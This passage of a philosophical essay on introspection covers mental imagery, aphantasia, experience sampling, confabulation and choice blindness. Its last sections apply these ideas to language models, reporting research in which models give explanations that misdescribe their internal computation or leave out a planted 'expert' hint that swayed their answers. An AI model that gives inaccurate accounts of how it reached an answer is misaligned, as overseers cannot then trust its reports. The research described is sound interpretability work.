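Pylyshyn (2002), in *Mental imagery*, argues that people misunderstand what they are doing when they "examine" an image. They are considering the possible scene that an inner state is about, so they learn nothing from the experience about the form of the representation. Evans had made a similar point about belief. If Ana says that the shutter is grey and reaches the pavement, she is describing a shutter, and nothing in her head needs to be grey or to reach anything.

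Pylyshyn also warns that if experience misleads us about how much we take in when we look at a scene, it could easily mislead us about mental images too. When we look at a room, we seem to see all of it in detail, but people who watch two alternating pictures often miss a large difference between them, even one near the middle. Psychologists call this "change blindness".

To explain the timings, Pylyshyn proposes that people who try to imagine an event draw on what they know about seeing such events, and re-enact as much of it as they can, including how long it takes. He calls this knowledge "tacit" because people can use it without being able to state it. Someone asked to imagine a performance of the *Minute Waltz* has not done so if they finish in ten seconds. Similarly, a student who imagines a speck flying across an island will let it take longer to reach a distant lake than a nearby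 tree, whatever form the student's representation takes.

He compares the mind to a sealed box that emits long and short pulses. Pairs of short pulses usually come before single short ones, except after a certain longer pattern. An engineer could study the wiring for years without finding the reason, because the pulses are English words in Morse code and the regularity comes from the spelling rule "*i* before *e* except after *c*". With the same wiring, the box would behave differently if it transmitted something else. The link between time and distance may likewise come from what people know about crossing islands.

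Pylyshyn's alternative to inner pictures, which he calls the "null hypothesis", is that mental images use the same form of representation as other reasoning and differ only in being about how things look. He admits that in his heart he does not believe this, but he defends it because he thinks nobody has said clearly how images are different.

### Putting the objection to the test

If people re-enact events when they imagine them, then changing the imagined event should change their response times. Pylyshyn and Liam Bannon showed people a map on which each light went out as another came on. The participants then imagined the map and pressed a button when they could "see" the new light. Their response times were unrelated to the distance between the lights. In another of Pylyshyn's experiments, people focused on one place on an imagined map and then gave the compass direction back to it from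 a second place. They had to attend to the second place to answer, but again distance did not affect their response times.

Kosslyn and his colleagues had a comparable result. They asked another eleven students to picture the island and focus on one place, then to decide as fast as possible whether a second place was on the island. The correlation between response time and distance fell to .09, and they concluded that these students had answered without scanning their images. Pylyshyn concludes from his experiments that distance matters only when the task leads people to imagine a journey. The compass experiment supports him better, because it is hard to work out the direction between two places without consulting something like a map. His participants may still have jumped from one part of an inner map to another, as the eye can jump across a page without tracing the space between.

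The objection also implies that people who only estimate how long scanning takes should produce the same pattern as people who do it. Pinker, Choate and Finke (1984), in *Mental extrapolation in patterns constructed from memory*, tested this with a task that made no mention of images or scanning. They showed 45 students a few dots for four seconds, removed them, and then showed an arrow. The students had to say whether the arrow pointed at a place where a dot had been. Their response times rose by about 19 milliseconds for each centimetre between the arrow and the dot, over distances of 1.5 to 12 centimetres. But when the tip of the arrow was right where the dot had been, they were unusually slow and made errors 37% of the time, compared with about 8% at distances of 3 centimetres or more. The researchers attribute this to the students' imprecise memory of the dots. A dot misremembered by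 a few millimetres will lie well off the line of an arrow that is almost touching it, but not of one that is far away.

They then described the experiment to 48 other students and asked them to guess the times and errors. The guessed times also rose in a straight line with distance (*r* = .98). But the guessers did not predict the slow responses at zero distance, and they expected errors to increase with distance, when errors were most common at short distances.

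| Distance from arrow to dot | Students who did the task | Students who guessed the results |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Slow, with most errors | Fastest, with fewest errors |
| From 1.5 cm upwards | Times rise with distance | Times rise with distance |
| From 3 cm upwards | Errors stay low and flat | Errors rise with distance |

Pylyshyn has two replies. First, asking people to predict an experiment tests their opinions about psychology, whereas his explanation concerns their knowledge of what seeing something is like. Second, the odd result at short distances had appeared in an earlier version of the study, where it surprised even the experimenters, and he thinks it probably has a separate cause, such as crowded objects competing for attention. The second reply is fair for the early result, but Pinker and colleagues designed the later study to enlarge the effect, and a longer delay before the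 arrow did produce more errors at 1.5 centimetres, as their explanation predicts. People who were only acting out a journey would have had no reason to make those errors. The straight line by itself is weaker evidence, because people can produce it by guessing.

Experimenters' expectations also affect imagery studies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Demand Characteristics in Imagery Experiments* describes how Margaret Intons-Peterson led some assistants to expect better performance with images and others to expect better performance with real objects. The assistants all read from the same script, but they read more slowly and clearly in the condition where they expected better performance, and their participants did better in that condition. Whatever the assistants expected, participants still took longer as distance and angle increased.

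Borst and Kosslyn (2008) found that people who scan what they see quickly also tend to scan their mental images quickly. To explain this, Pylyshyn would have to say that each person tacitly knows their own scanning speed. That is possible, since everyone has a lifetime's practice at looking, but a simpler explanation is that the two kinds of scanning share a mechanism.

A shared mechanism need not be visual. *Spatial Knowledge via Auditory Information for Blind Individuals* describes experiments in which people learned the positions of several sound sources from a verbal description and then imagined travelling between them. The time this took was related to the distance even in people blind from birth, though less strongly than in the other participants. So the island experiment supports, at most, a representation that preserves distances, which someone who has never seen anything could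 have.

### What brain evidence added

Parts of the early visual cortex, at the back of the brain, form a distorted map of what the eyes see, in which neighbouring points in the scene activate neighbouring points in the tissue. Kosslyn suggested that mental images appear on this map. In 1999 he and his colleagues reported that the area became active when people compared patterns of stripes from memory with their eyes closed, and that magnetic pulses aimed at it slowed their answers. The activity therefore seemed to help people make the comparison, unlike the screen in Stich's fantasy, which surgeons could remove without changing anything.

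Pylyshyn replies that imagery and vision can share brain mechanisms without either using a picture, and that the brain findings would not establish a picture-like display even if they were all correct. The cortical map is also flat and bounded and moves with the eyes, whereas an imagined room extends behind the person imagining it. Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis (2002) answer that their view allows for differences between imagery and perception, that tacit knowledge cannot fully explain the experiments, and that only knowledge about the brain will settle the debate.

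The brain findings make a purely sentence-like account of images harder to maintain, but neither side settled anything by examining its own images more carefully. If introspection could reveal whether an image is a picture or a description, thirty years of timing experiments and brain scans would have been unnecessary. People seem to know something about what they are doing, since students who said they had scanned their image as instructed took longer when the distance was greater. But they could know that they were imagining an island without knowing whether the image was a picture or a description.

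### People who report no images

Some people say they cannot form visual images at will. Researchers call this aphantasia, and *Living and learning with a blind mind's eye* (2025) puts its frequency at about 2–5% of the population. Francis Galton noticed in the nineteenth century that many scientists reported very weak imagery. If people rely on mental images to solve rotation tasks, those without them should do badly.

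People with aphantasia mostly do well on imagery tasks. *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* (2024) lists studies in which they were at least as accurate as other people at mental rotation, though several found them slower. One participant described using a sense of space and movement instead of a picture. *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* (2025) describes work by Jianghao Liu and Paolo Bartolomeo in which people had to imagine things and compare them, for example by saying whether a beaver or a fox is longer. Those with aphantasia made no more mistakes than people with ordinary or vivid imagery, but they were slower on every kind of question except those about spatial layout.

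Perhaps people with aphantasia solve these problems with a different form of representation, and so are right to deny having pictures. Liu and Bartolomeo suggest instead that they generate imagery but have no conscious experience of it. They would then be describing their experience correctly but be wrong about the form of the representation they use. Their accuracy on the problems cannot by itself decide between these explanations. Christianne Jacobs and colleagues found one person with aphantasia who matched other people on a memory task that seemed to need imagery but did worse when it required great precision. Non-visual methods may be enough for the easier versions.

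Brain recordings offer some support for unconscious imagery. Shuai Chang and colleagues reported in 2025 that activity in the early visual cortex of people with aphantasia carried information about which pattern they were trying to picture. But this activity did not match the activity when they saw the patterns, so it may have been a trace of the attempt in some altered form.

The reports fit with other things people say about themselves. In *Hippocampal-occipital connectivity reflects autobiographical memory deficits in aphantasia* (2024), people with aphantasia said that only 20% of the personal memories they retrieved were vivid, compared with 86% in the comparison group, but they did not report trouble finding their way around. This suggests a difference between visual and spatial imagination rather than a general reluctance to claim any ability. We can accept that their experience lacks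 pictures without accepting that their representations also lack them.

### Hurlburt's beeper

Experiments with islands and cubes ask people to form images on demand. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt wanted to know what goes on in people's minds when nobody has given them a task. In his method, called "descriptive experience sampling", a person wears a device that beeps at random during an ordinary day. At each beep, she notes what she was experiencing in the moment before it. According to *Pristine Inner Experience and Descriptive Experience Sampling*, the device usually beeps about six times over three hours, an interview follows within 24 hours, and the cycle is repeated on four to ten days.

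The interview always starts by asking what, if anything, was in the person's experience at the moment of the beep. Interviewers discourage general remarks such as "I always think in words". According to *Inner experience in the scanner*, they ask about inner speech or mental images only if her own description leads there. Over several days, she practices separating what was present from what she assumes must have been.

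Heavey and Hurlburt (2008) sampled ten moments of experience from each of 30 people in *The phenomena of inner experience*. Inner speech occurred in 26% of the moments, inner seeing in 34%, and thought with neither words nor images in 22%. Feelings and attention to sensations were about as common, and a moment could contain more than one of these. The mixture varied widely from person to person.

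Other methods give much higher figures for thinking in words. In an early study described in *Inner Speech*, students filled in a short questionnaire at each random beep and reported an interior monologue about three-quarters of the time. In *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics*, Hurlburt, Heavey and colleagues (2021) found that questionnaires gave frequencies two to four times as high as beeper sampling with interviews.

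Jane, a participant in *What goes on in the resting-state?*, was confident at the start that words made up 90 or 95% of her inner experience. Even when the researchers counted every hint of a word, words appeared in only 14% of her samples from daily life and 25% of those taken in a brain scanner. If the samples were representative and her descriptions of them were accurate, her general belief was badly wrong. One case can't show how common such mistakes are. The group comparisons don't show this either, because they compare methods without counting how many people had to give up a belief about themselves.

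Hurlburt concludes that people describe particular moments well after training but generalise about themselves badly. The gap between the two methods also has other possible explanations. Someone who ticks "interior monologue" may mean only that she was thinking, and someone being interviewed may learn not to say "speech" unless she recalls a definite voice. *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics by Self-Report* acknowledges that responding to a beep necessarily disturbs the experience. The gap shows that at least one method misrepresents how often people think in words, but it does not by itself show that the interviews are accurate.

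The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who wrote a book with Hurlburt about interviews with one participant, has broader doubts. He thinks people are often wrong about their current experience, even in calm conditions and after careful thought. For example, someone who forms an image of the front of her house may find it hard to say how much of it is clear at once, or whether the edges have any definite colour. He accepts that asking about one moment is better than asking about a lifetime, but he doesn't think this removes the problem. The interview can take place a day after the beep, so the person must rely on notes and memory, and talking with the interviewer may shape what she remembers.

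Jane's reports contradicted her own theory, which is some evidence against the suspicion that people just repeat their theories. Her case is weaker evidence that the researchers didn't influence her, because they already had a category for thoughts like hers.

### Thoughts with neither words nor pictures

Hurlburt calls that category "unsymbolised thinking", in which a person has a definite thought but experiences no words, images or other symbols that convey it. These thoughts made up 25% of Jane's samples in daily life and 39% in the scanner. At one beep, she was wondering whether it is possible to do two things at once and give 100% to both. She was sure that the ideas of "100%" and "at once" were part of the thought, and equally sure that there had been no words. At another beep, she was thinking about how students on Master's courses choose and write a thesis. She also saw a dark, floating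 after-image of the scanner, but it had nothing to do with what she was thinking.

Hurlburt and Akhter (2008) say that they and their colleagues have examined thousands of such thoughts from hundreds of people. The descriptions can be surprisingly particular. In one, "it sounds like an old lady" was more accurate than "I sound like an old lady", although neither sentence had passed through the person's mind. If the sound was hers, the two sentences are true in the same circumstances, so she was apparently describing how she had thought of the sound. Truth conditions don't capture that difference, but it need not have been a matter of wording.

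Unsymbolised thoughts seem to be the clearest support for the claim that introspection yields only content. Jane can say what she was wondering, but when the interviewer asks how the thought was present to her, she can add only that it was not in words or pictures. This answer does go beyond content, because she is reporting what her experience lacked, but we cannot infer from it what her brain used to represent the thought. Fodor's inner sentences could have carried it without her hearing them, because his theory does not require people to experience the sentences they think in.

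Agustín Vicente and Fernando Martínez-Manrique have proposed an explanation that does involve words. Roughly, the mind starts to prepare a piece of inner speech and stops before producing any sound, so the person is aware of what she was about to say but hears nothing. Gregory (2018), in *The Nature of Unsymbolized Thinking*, finds this explanation attractive, though he raises a question about it. If it is right, Jane reported her experience correctly, even though her thought was closely related to speech. Her report would be the same if the thought were instead a by-product of a map or of some form that nobody has described.

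Hurlburt accepts these reports as accurate. He thinks a thought can be directly present in experience, as a pain or a colour can, and that careful people can notice it. Many are surprised to find such thoughts, which is hard to explain if they are only reporting what they expected to find.

A sceptic like Schwitzgebel can reply that people find it harder to report what was absent from their experience than what was present. Jane may remember no words because there were none, or because a few faint ones had faded by the time she started to write. We can't tell which from her confidence. Researchers who sample people's experience in a scanner could look for activity in areas that handle the sounds of words. Such activity would count against her report, but its absence would not settle what form the thought took.

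Peter Carruthers, who holds that people interpret themselves much as they interpret others, denies that unsymbolised thoughts are present in experience. On his account, when the beep sounds, a person works out what she must have been thinking from her situation, her behaviour and whatever she had just felt or pictured. She does this so fast that the answer seems to come from looking inward. Suppose a shopper is holding a box of cereal in each hand when the beep sounds. She may report that she was wondering, without words or images, which was cheaper, but someone watching her might have guessed the same from what she was doing.

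This is plausible for the shopper but much less so for Jane. She was lying in a scanner, and nothing about her posture suggested a question about doing two things at once. Carruthers can appeal to clues that an observer would lack. The interviewer had raised the topic a few days earlier, and Jane was attending to the noise of the machine while she thought, which gave her an example of divided attention. But to infer from these clues that she was wondering about "100%", she would have needed a lot of luck or another clue, such as a fragment of an image that she then forgot. Carruthers's account would be stronger if someone found such fragments.

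David Pitt takes nearly the opposite view, that thinking involves an experience of its own, separate from any words, images or feelings that come with it. His argument has three steps.

1. A person can know, without inferring it, that she is thinking rather than seeing or hearing, and which thought she is having.
2. She can know this about a conscious state only because being in that state is like something for her.
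3. So there is something it is like to think a given thought, and it differs from what it is like to think any other.

If Pitt is right, unsymbolised thinking is what remains when nothing sensory accompanies the thought, and Jane knew what she was wondering from what it was like to wonder it. He can also answer Dretske, because he holds that introspection reveals both that we think and what we think. Pitt's opponents mostly dispute the second step. Nichols and Stich's mechanism, which copies a representation into a belief about oneself, would give a person immediate knowledge of her thought even if thinking it felt like nothing. Carruthers rejects the first step because he holds that this knowledge comes from interpretation.

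If Pitt's theory is right, introspection reveals more than the bare statement "I think that *p*", but it does not follow that people can tell what form their thoughts take. On his view, the experience of a thought varies with its content. To tell an inner map from an inner sentence with the same content, people would need the experience to vary with form too, and Pitt's argument gives no reason to expect that.

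Carruthers and Pitt make different predictions about mistakes. If people infer their wordless thoughts, as Carruthers holds, misleading clues should lead them to report thoughts they never had, as confidently as Jane. An experimenter could test this by arranging a situation that strongly suggests one thought to someone who is thinking another, and setting off the beeper then. If people recognise their thoughts by what they are like, as Pitt holds, they should seldom make this mistake.

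## Explaining one's own choice or sum: shoppers and a language model

People often know what they chose without knowing what led them to choose it. *Verbal Reports on Mental Processes* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which researchers posing as consumer surveyors laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position. When the interviewer asked directly whether position might have affected their choice, virtually everybody denied it.

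The researchers discovered the effect of position by accident, while trying without success to influence people through the smell of the garments. They suggest that shoppers hold off on the items they see early because they are used to looking around first. But *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists many experiments in which people choosing among highlighter pens, chewing gum or pictures of faces favoured the middle of a row instead. To explain how position affected her choice, a shopper would have needed to understand something that still puzzles psychologists.

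She could easily say something about the stockings, though, such as "Because it's so sheer." Malle calls this an unmarked belief reason. It may be true, and it would be a good reason to rate the pair highly. But the other three pairs were just as sheer, so it cannot explain why she preferred this one. She was asked about the process behind her choice, but she answered with a fact that would justify the result.

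Perhaps she misunderstood the question. In a survey about quality, "Why did you choose that pair?" sounds like a question about the pair's merits. This would excuse her first answer but not her denial that position had any effect.

### Overlooked causes and invented ones

In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". Later they had to name a detergent, among other things. Memorising the pairs raised the average frequency of the intended answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as the reason for an answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

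Many of these students may have been right. If 10% of students give the intended answer without memorising the pairs, then about half of those who gave it after memorising them would have given it anyway. Nisbett and Wilson similarly concede that people may often have been right to say that something else mattered more.

People who cite causes that had no effect are harder to defend. In a third study, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken woman accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving they found the scene, but 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the scene's effect on them. In a fourth study, students watched an interview with a teacher who was either warm or cold. Those who saw the cold version disliked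 his accent and said it had made them like him less. But his accent was the same in both versions and only his manner differed, so disliking him had made them dislike his accent.

These examples do not show how often people are wrong in general, because the researchers, as they admit, picked situations where they expected mistakes. However, most of the factors they expected to influence people had no effect, and many they expected to be irrelevant mattered. They were no better at predicting the effects than the participants were at reporting them.

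### Comparing participants with observers

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain their responses by applying theories about what causes what, many of which they learn from their culture. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests may be relying on a rule that people generally enjoy parties when they like the guests, and the only private information he needs is whether his worst enemies were there.

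If this is right, someone who only reads a description of the situation should be able to explain a person's response as well as that person can. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by giving women a long file about an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. They varied five facts: whether the applicant was attractive, was academically outstanding, had spilt coffee at the interview, or had been in a car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each fact had affected each rating. A group of observers guessed, without seeing the file, how such facts would affect their own ratings.

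| Judgment about the applicant | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of readers' reports with the real effects |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable | .89 | −.31 |
| How sympathetic to clients | .84 | .14 |
| How intelligent | .99 | .94 |
| How flexible | .77 | .11 |

The readers were accurate only about intelligence, where everybody knows academic success is supposed to count. The observers were just as accurate there, with a correlation of .98. Nisbett and Wilson therefore set a stricter test for awareness, in which a correct report is evidence that someone has introspected a cause only if she is more accurate than observers who have a general description of the situation.

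The results are less decisive than they look in the table. Each correlation compares averages for only five facts, so the low ones are imprecise. The averages also hide differences between readers. A woman might have minded spilt coffee far more than most people do and known this about herself, but the averages would not show it. The test is still a good one, and researchers have since applied a version of it to language models.

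### Defending a choice one did not make

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) write in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that Nisbett and Wilson's article may be the most cited in the recent study of consciousness, but that no research programme had continued its experiments. They intended their method, "choice blindness", to fill this gap. *Choice Blindness summary* (2011) describes it as a way to intervene between a person's decision and its outcome.

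Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of these trials for each person, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph instead. People noticed the switch at once on about 13% of the switched trials, or about a quarter if we include those who later said they had suspected something. On most of the other switched trials, people explained why they had preferred the face they had turned down, and sometimes cited details that only that face had.

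According to the BPS Research Digest, their explanations did not differ from ordinary ones in emotional engagement, detail or confidence. Petter Johansson told the Digest that later interviews confirmed that people had missed the switch and were not just afraid to say that something odd was going on. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* reports that the effect also persists when researchers take attention and engagement with the task into account.

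This experiment avoids a weakness of the stocking study. The evidence that position affected shoppers' choices is statistical, so it can't show that position determined any particular shopper's choice. In the photograph experiment, the experimenter knows which face each person picked. If someone is handed the other photograph and says she chose that face for its smile, her explanation must be wrong, because she didn't choose it.

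She may still have known her reasons when she chose, then forgotten the first face and looked for something attractive in the one she was holding. On an ordinary trial, looking at the face in her hand would lead her to the merits of the one she did choose, and those may well be what attracted her. So a person can often explain her choice correctly without any access to how she made it, if she still has the chosen thing in front of her. The two sets of explanations were similar, which suggests that people may do this on ordinary trials too, although three broad ratings could easily miss a difference.

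### Carruthers's interpretive account

Someone explaining another person's choice of photograph would also look at the photograph and think about what people find attractive. Carruthers holds that we know all our own beliefs, desires and intentions by methods of this kind. Peters (2018) explains and criticises this theory in *Introspection, mindreading, and the transparency of belief*.

According to Carruthers, people work out what they themselves think with the same mental system they use to work out what others think. The system has more evidence about their own thoughts, because it can use inner speech, mental images and feelings as well as behaviour and circumstances, but it has no direct access to their beliefs and desires. If Ana hears the words "the shop's shut" in her head, the system interprets them as expressing a belief, much as it would if a neighbour had said them aloud. It normally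 does this unconsciously, so it seems to Ana that she simply knows what she believes.

Psychologists say people "confabulate" when they sincerely give an explanation that is not based on the real cause. Carruthers points out that people who confabulate about their attitudes also have the impression of direct access to them, so that impression is poor evidence that anyone has such access. Since people who confabulate must be interpreting themselves, he thinks it simpler to suppose that people always learn their attitudes by interpretation than to add a second method.

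He can also cite an analysis of 178 studies of false belief by Henry Wellman and colleagues, which found that children learn to attribute false beliefs to themselves at the same age as to others. If children had the mechanism Nichols and Stich propose, which copies beliefs into reports, one might expect them to succeed earlier with their own beliefs. However, the questions about themselves typically concern a belief they have just given up, and a mechanism that copies current beliefs would not help them answer.

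Peters objects that the experiments show at most that we often lack direct access to our attitudes, not that we always lack it. His alternative also starts from our understanding of other people. He suggests that children learn they can find out whether somebody believes something by asking her whether it is true. They then put the same question to themselves, which is Evans's transparency method. On this account, people do not have to interpret themselves each time they use the method.

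The experiments also test something narrower than Carruthers's conclusion. The shopper was wrong about what caused her judgment, but she was apparently right that she judged the right-hand pair to be the best. The people with the photographs were wrong about a preference they had expressed moments earlier, so a failure of memory could explain the mistake. To support Carruthers fully, an experiment would have to show people confidently misreporting an attitude while they had it.

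### Which reports to trust

The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can accurately report information they are attending to, especially if they think aloud while working. They thought people do worse when somebody asks them later, or asks about something they never attended to, because then they have to infer an answer.

This distinction explains why the shoppers did badly. None of them was thinking "this one is on the right" when she chose. By contrast, a person who adds 36 and 59 in her head by the method taught at school has to keep "five, carry one" in mind, and she could say it aloud. Likewise, the people in Hamilton and Sanford's alphabet experiment had attended to the letters they reported running through.

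In a related argument about the stockings, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) holds that sceptics look for the psychological causes of a decision, when the proper target of introspection is the process of deciding. On this view, a shopper might correctly report that she had hesitated between two pairs, even if she had no idea what finally made her choose the one on the right. This defends introspection by limiting what it can do. People who ask "Why did you choose that?" usually want to know what made the difference, and the shopper still could not tell them.

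Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that their studies could not show that people are never accurate about such processes. They wrote that to test this, researchers would have to interrupt people in the middle of a process or coach them in introspection. The beeper studies do something like interrupting people. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues tried coaching in 2013. They repeated the experiment with the switched photographs, but for some choices an interviewer guided participants through a careful description of how they had chosen. With this help, participants detected the switch about 80% of the time.

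So people retained more information about their choices than ordinary questioning revealed. But someone can detect a switch just by remembering which face she picked, and a long description may help her remember it. She could still be wrong about what attracted her to that face.

### How a language model added 36 and 59

Researchers can look directly for the steps behind a language model's answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an investigation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models, as it added 36 and 59.

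The model's activations are hard to read, so the researchers trained a second, more readable network to imitate much of its computation. Its units, called "features", each become active for a recognisable kind of input. To find out what the features involved in addition responded to, the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They then traced which features contributed to the answer 95, and found two main pathways that run in parallel.

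1. On the rough pathway, a feature for adding a number near 57 contributes to one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. This in turn contributes to a feature for a sum near 92.
2. On the last-digit pathway, a feature for adding a number that ends in 9 contributes to one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. This in turn contributes to a feature for a sum that ends in 5.

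These features respond to ranges, which is why 57 and 92 differ slightly from 59 and 95. The first pathway gives the approximate size of the sum and the second gives its last digit. Together they favour 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers checked the last-digit pathway by interfering with it. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no explicit sum. In one such text, a reference to volume 36 of a journal, the model had to predict the year of publication. The year before the first volume was 1959, and 1959 plus 36 is 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This resembles the test in which Stich's surgeons cover one line on the screen, because changing one part of the computation changed the result as one would expect from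 that part's supposed content.

The researchers also asked the model for the sum in ordinary words, and found the same kinds of features active. When they then asked how it had got its answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

As a description of the sum, this is correct. Six and nine make 15, and carrying the 1 is a valid way to get 95. But "I carried the 1" is also a claim about what happened in the model. It is true only if a calculation with the last digits produced a 1 and a calculation with the tens used it. The pathways the researchers traced contain no such step. In those pathways, the rough estimate makes the answer 95 rather than 85, as the carried 1 does on paper.

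The reply therefore has the same fault as the shopper's remark about sheerness. It gives facts that would justify the result, but the question was how the result came about.

Anthropic suggests that the mismatch may come from training. The model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, which usually describe carrying. It had to learn to do sums in a single step without such guidance, and it could use any internal method that produced the right digits. This kind of training does not compare the explanation with the method.

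This case calls for caution because, even for short inputs, the tracing captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and some of what it shows may be an artefact of the readable network. The evidence that the two pathways exist is therefore stronger than the evidence that nothing in the model represents a carry. The study also covers only one model, from 2024. The model's explanations were sometimes right. When it worked out the square root of 0.64 in writing, the researchers found features for the intermediate step it described, the square root of 64. But it sometimes described a calculation they found no trace of when it had to find the cosine of a large number.

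### Carrying the one in writing

Writing "carry the 1" can help a model reach the answer only if the model writes it before answering, because whatever it has written becomes part of its input. Ericsson and Simon drew a similar distinction for people, between thinking aloud during a task and explaining it later.

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied both internal and written carries in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small model. Its developers have published versions from successive stages of its later training. The first stage trains the model on examples of good answers, and the second on comparisons between better and worse ones. The third rewards correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as sums. Dalton gave these versions sums of two-, four- and six-digit numbers.

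Dalton trained simple classifiers, called "probes", to predict from the model's activations whether a column of the sum involved a carry. The probes were about as accurate for the version after the third stage as for the version after the first. But their accuracy shows only that the activations contained this information. To test whether the model used it, Dalton took matched pairs of sums that differed in whether a 1 was carried into a certain column, and replaced activations from one sum with activations from the other. If the model relied on these activations, the digit in that column should have changed by one and the rest of the answer should have stayed the same. In 64 pairs, the more successful of two replacement methods gave the predicted answer 12.5% of the time in the final version and 1.6% of the time in the first. The other method never gave it. Dalton may have replaced the wrong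 activations, or the model may not represent carries as separate items.

The evidence that the written carries mattered was clearer. Dalton blocked the model from using particular passages of its own reasoning and measured how much its later predictions changed. In the final version, blocking statements about carries changed the predictions more than blocking random passages did. Dalton also made each version continue from another's reasoning, and all three answered most accurately with text from the final version.

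Written reasoning made the final version's answers only 6.2 percentage points more accurate. This was the only significant gain among the three versions, but it was not significantly larger than the first version's gain. The version after the second stage was also sensitive to statements about carries, yet it did not improve by a similar amount. The final version sometimes never finished reasoning, so Dalton analysed only the attempts that finished. A passage can also influence an answer without fully describing how the model reached it. When a model writes "carry the 1" before answering, the statement may well describe a real step, but an experiment is needed to determine whether it does.

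### Training models to explain their own computations

If models explain themselves badly because nobody trained them on correct explanations, training might help. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used existing analysis methods to find facts about a model's internal workings, then trained a copy of the model to state those facts. They also trained different models to explain the same target. If a model has special access to itself, its copy should learn to explain it better than the other models do. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's test, with the other models as the observers.

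The researchers set three tasks. In the first, the explainer received a pattern taken from the target's activations and had to say what kind of text makes that pattern active. In the second, it had to predict the effect of replacing an activation, for example how the answer to "Paris is the capital of" changes after inserting an activation from a sentence about Rome. In the third, the target answered a multiple-choice question with a hint, such as "Hint: A", and the explainer had to predict whether and how the answer would change without the hint. The table gives scores out of 100.

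| Task | Trained copy of the target | Different model, trained the same way | Target without such training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe what activates a pattern | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| Predict the effect of replacing an activation | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Predict the effect of removing a hint | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |

Training made a large difference in all three tasks, and the copies always did better than the different model. On the third task, the untrained model predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had arranged the questions so that it would in about half. Most shoppers would have failed a similar question about position.

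A copy's advantage in explaining the target seems to depend on how similar their activations are, which makes its "special access" less mysterious. In the first task, two close relatives of the target, trained in the same way, scored 77.0 and 77.1, no worse than the target's own copy. A much larger relative scored 63.9, or 74.1 when the researchers first trained a translation between its activations and the target's. Similarly, a human twin might explain her sister's choices well because the two are alike, but we wouldn't call that introspection.

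In the third task, the copy could also predict the effect of the hint by working out what it would itself answer without one. This would be simulation in Gordon's sense, and it would succeed because a copy tends to answer as the original does. The copy would not need to detect anything about how the original computed its answer.

Li and colleagues also note that the copies explain themselves only in a loose sense, because training changes each copy while its explanations describe the unchanged original. The training answers come from other methods of analysis, so the copies can learn those methods' mistakes. When much depends on an explanation, the researchers recommend checking it against more rigorous methods.

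### What would count against a claim about self-explanation

A model can correctly explain its answer by reasoning from the question and the answer alone. Showing that it does more requires evidence that whatever caused the answer also affects the explanation. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes a standard for such evidence.

The experiments begin with a cause that is easy to control. Before each multiple-choice question, the model reads that an expert has concluded that a certain option, always a wrong one, is correct. Over 2,116 questions, this sentence raised the rate at which three models chose that option by 63.8 to 68.3 percentage points, from about 22% without it. When the models then had to explain their answers, three of the four tested attributed the answer to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

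These omissions resemble those of the shoppers, but they have two possible causes. The computation that produces the explanation may never use the information about the expert, or the information may influence the explanation without being mentioned in it. Researchers cannot tell which from the text alone, so they have to examine the model's activations.

According to Eftekharizadeh, the usual kinds of internal evidence do not settle it either. A researcher may find a few components that account for most of an effect, but some components matter for any fluent text. Copying activations from the answer into the explanation may shift the output, but inserting almost any foreign activation disturbs it. A pattern may predict which option the expert named, but a model may contain information that it does not use. Dalton's probes, for example, could detect carries that nobody could then control.

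Each positive result therefore needs a comparison that leaves out the particular information in question and keeps other things as similar as possible. Let Δ(*I*<sub>C</sub>) be the effect of an intervention that is supposed to work through information *C*, and Δ(*I*₀) the effect of a matched intervention without *C*. Then what counts as evidence is the difference:

specificity = Δ(*I*<sub>C</sub>) − Δ(*I*₀)

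In the strongest case, Eftekharizadeh found a pattern that predicted very accurately which option the expert had named (*R*² = .95). But most of the effect of changing the activations along this pattern did not depend on which option the expert had named. The change affected the output more than a change in a random direction did, which many researchers would have accepted as proof, but a pattern fitted to shuffled labels by the same procedure still produced between 61% and 76% of the effect.

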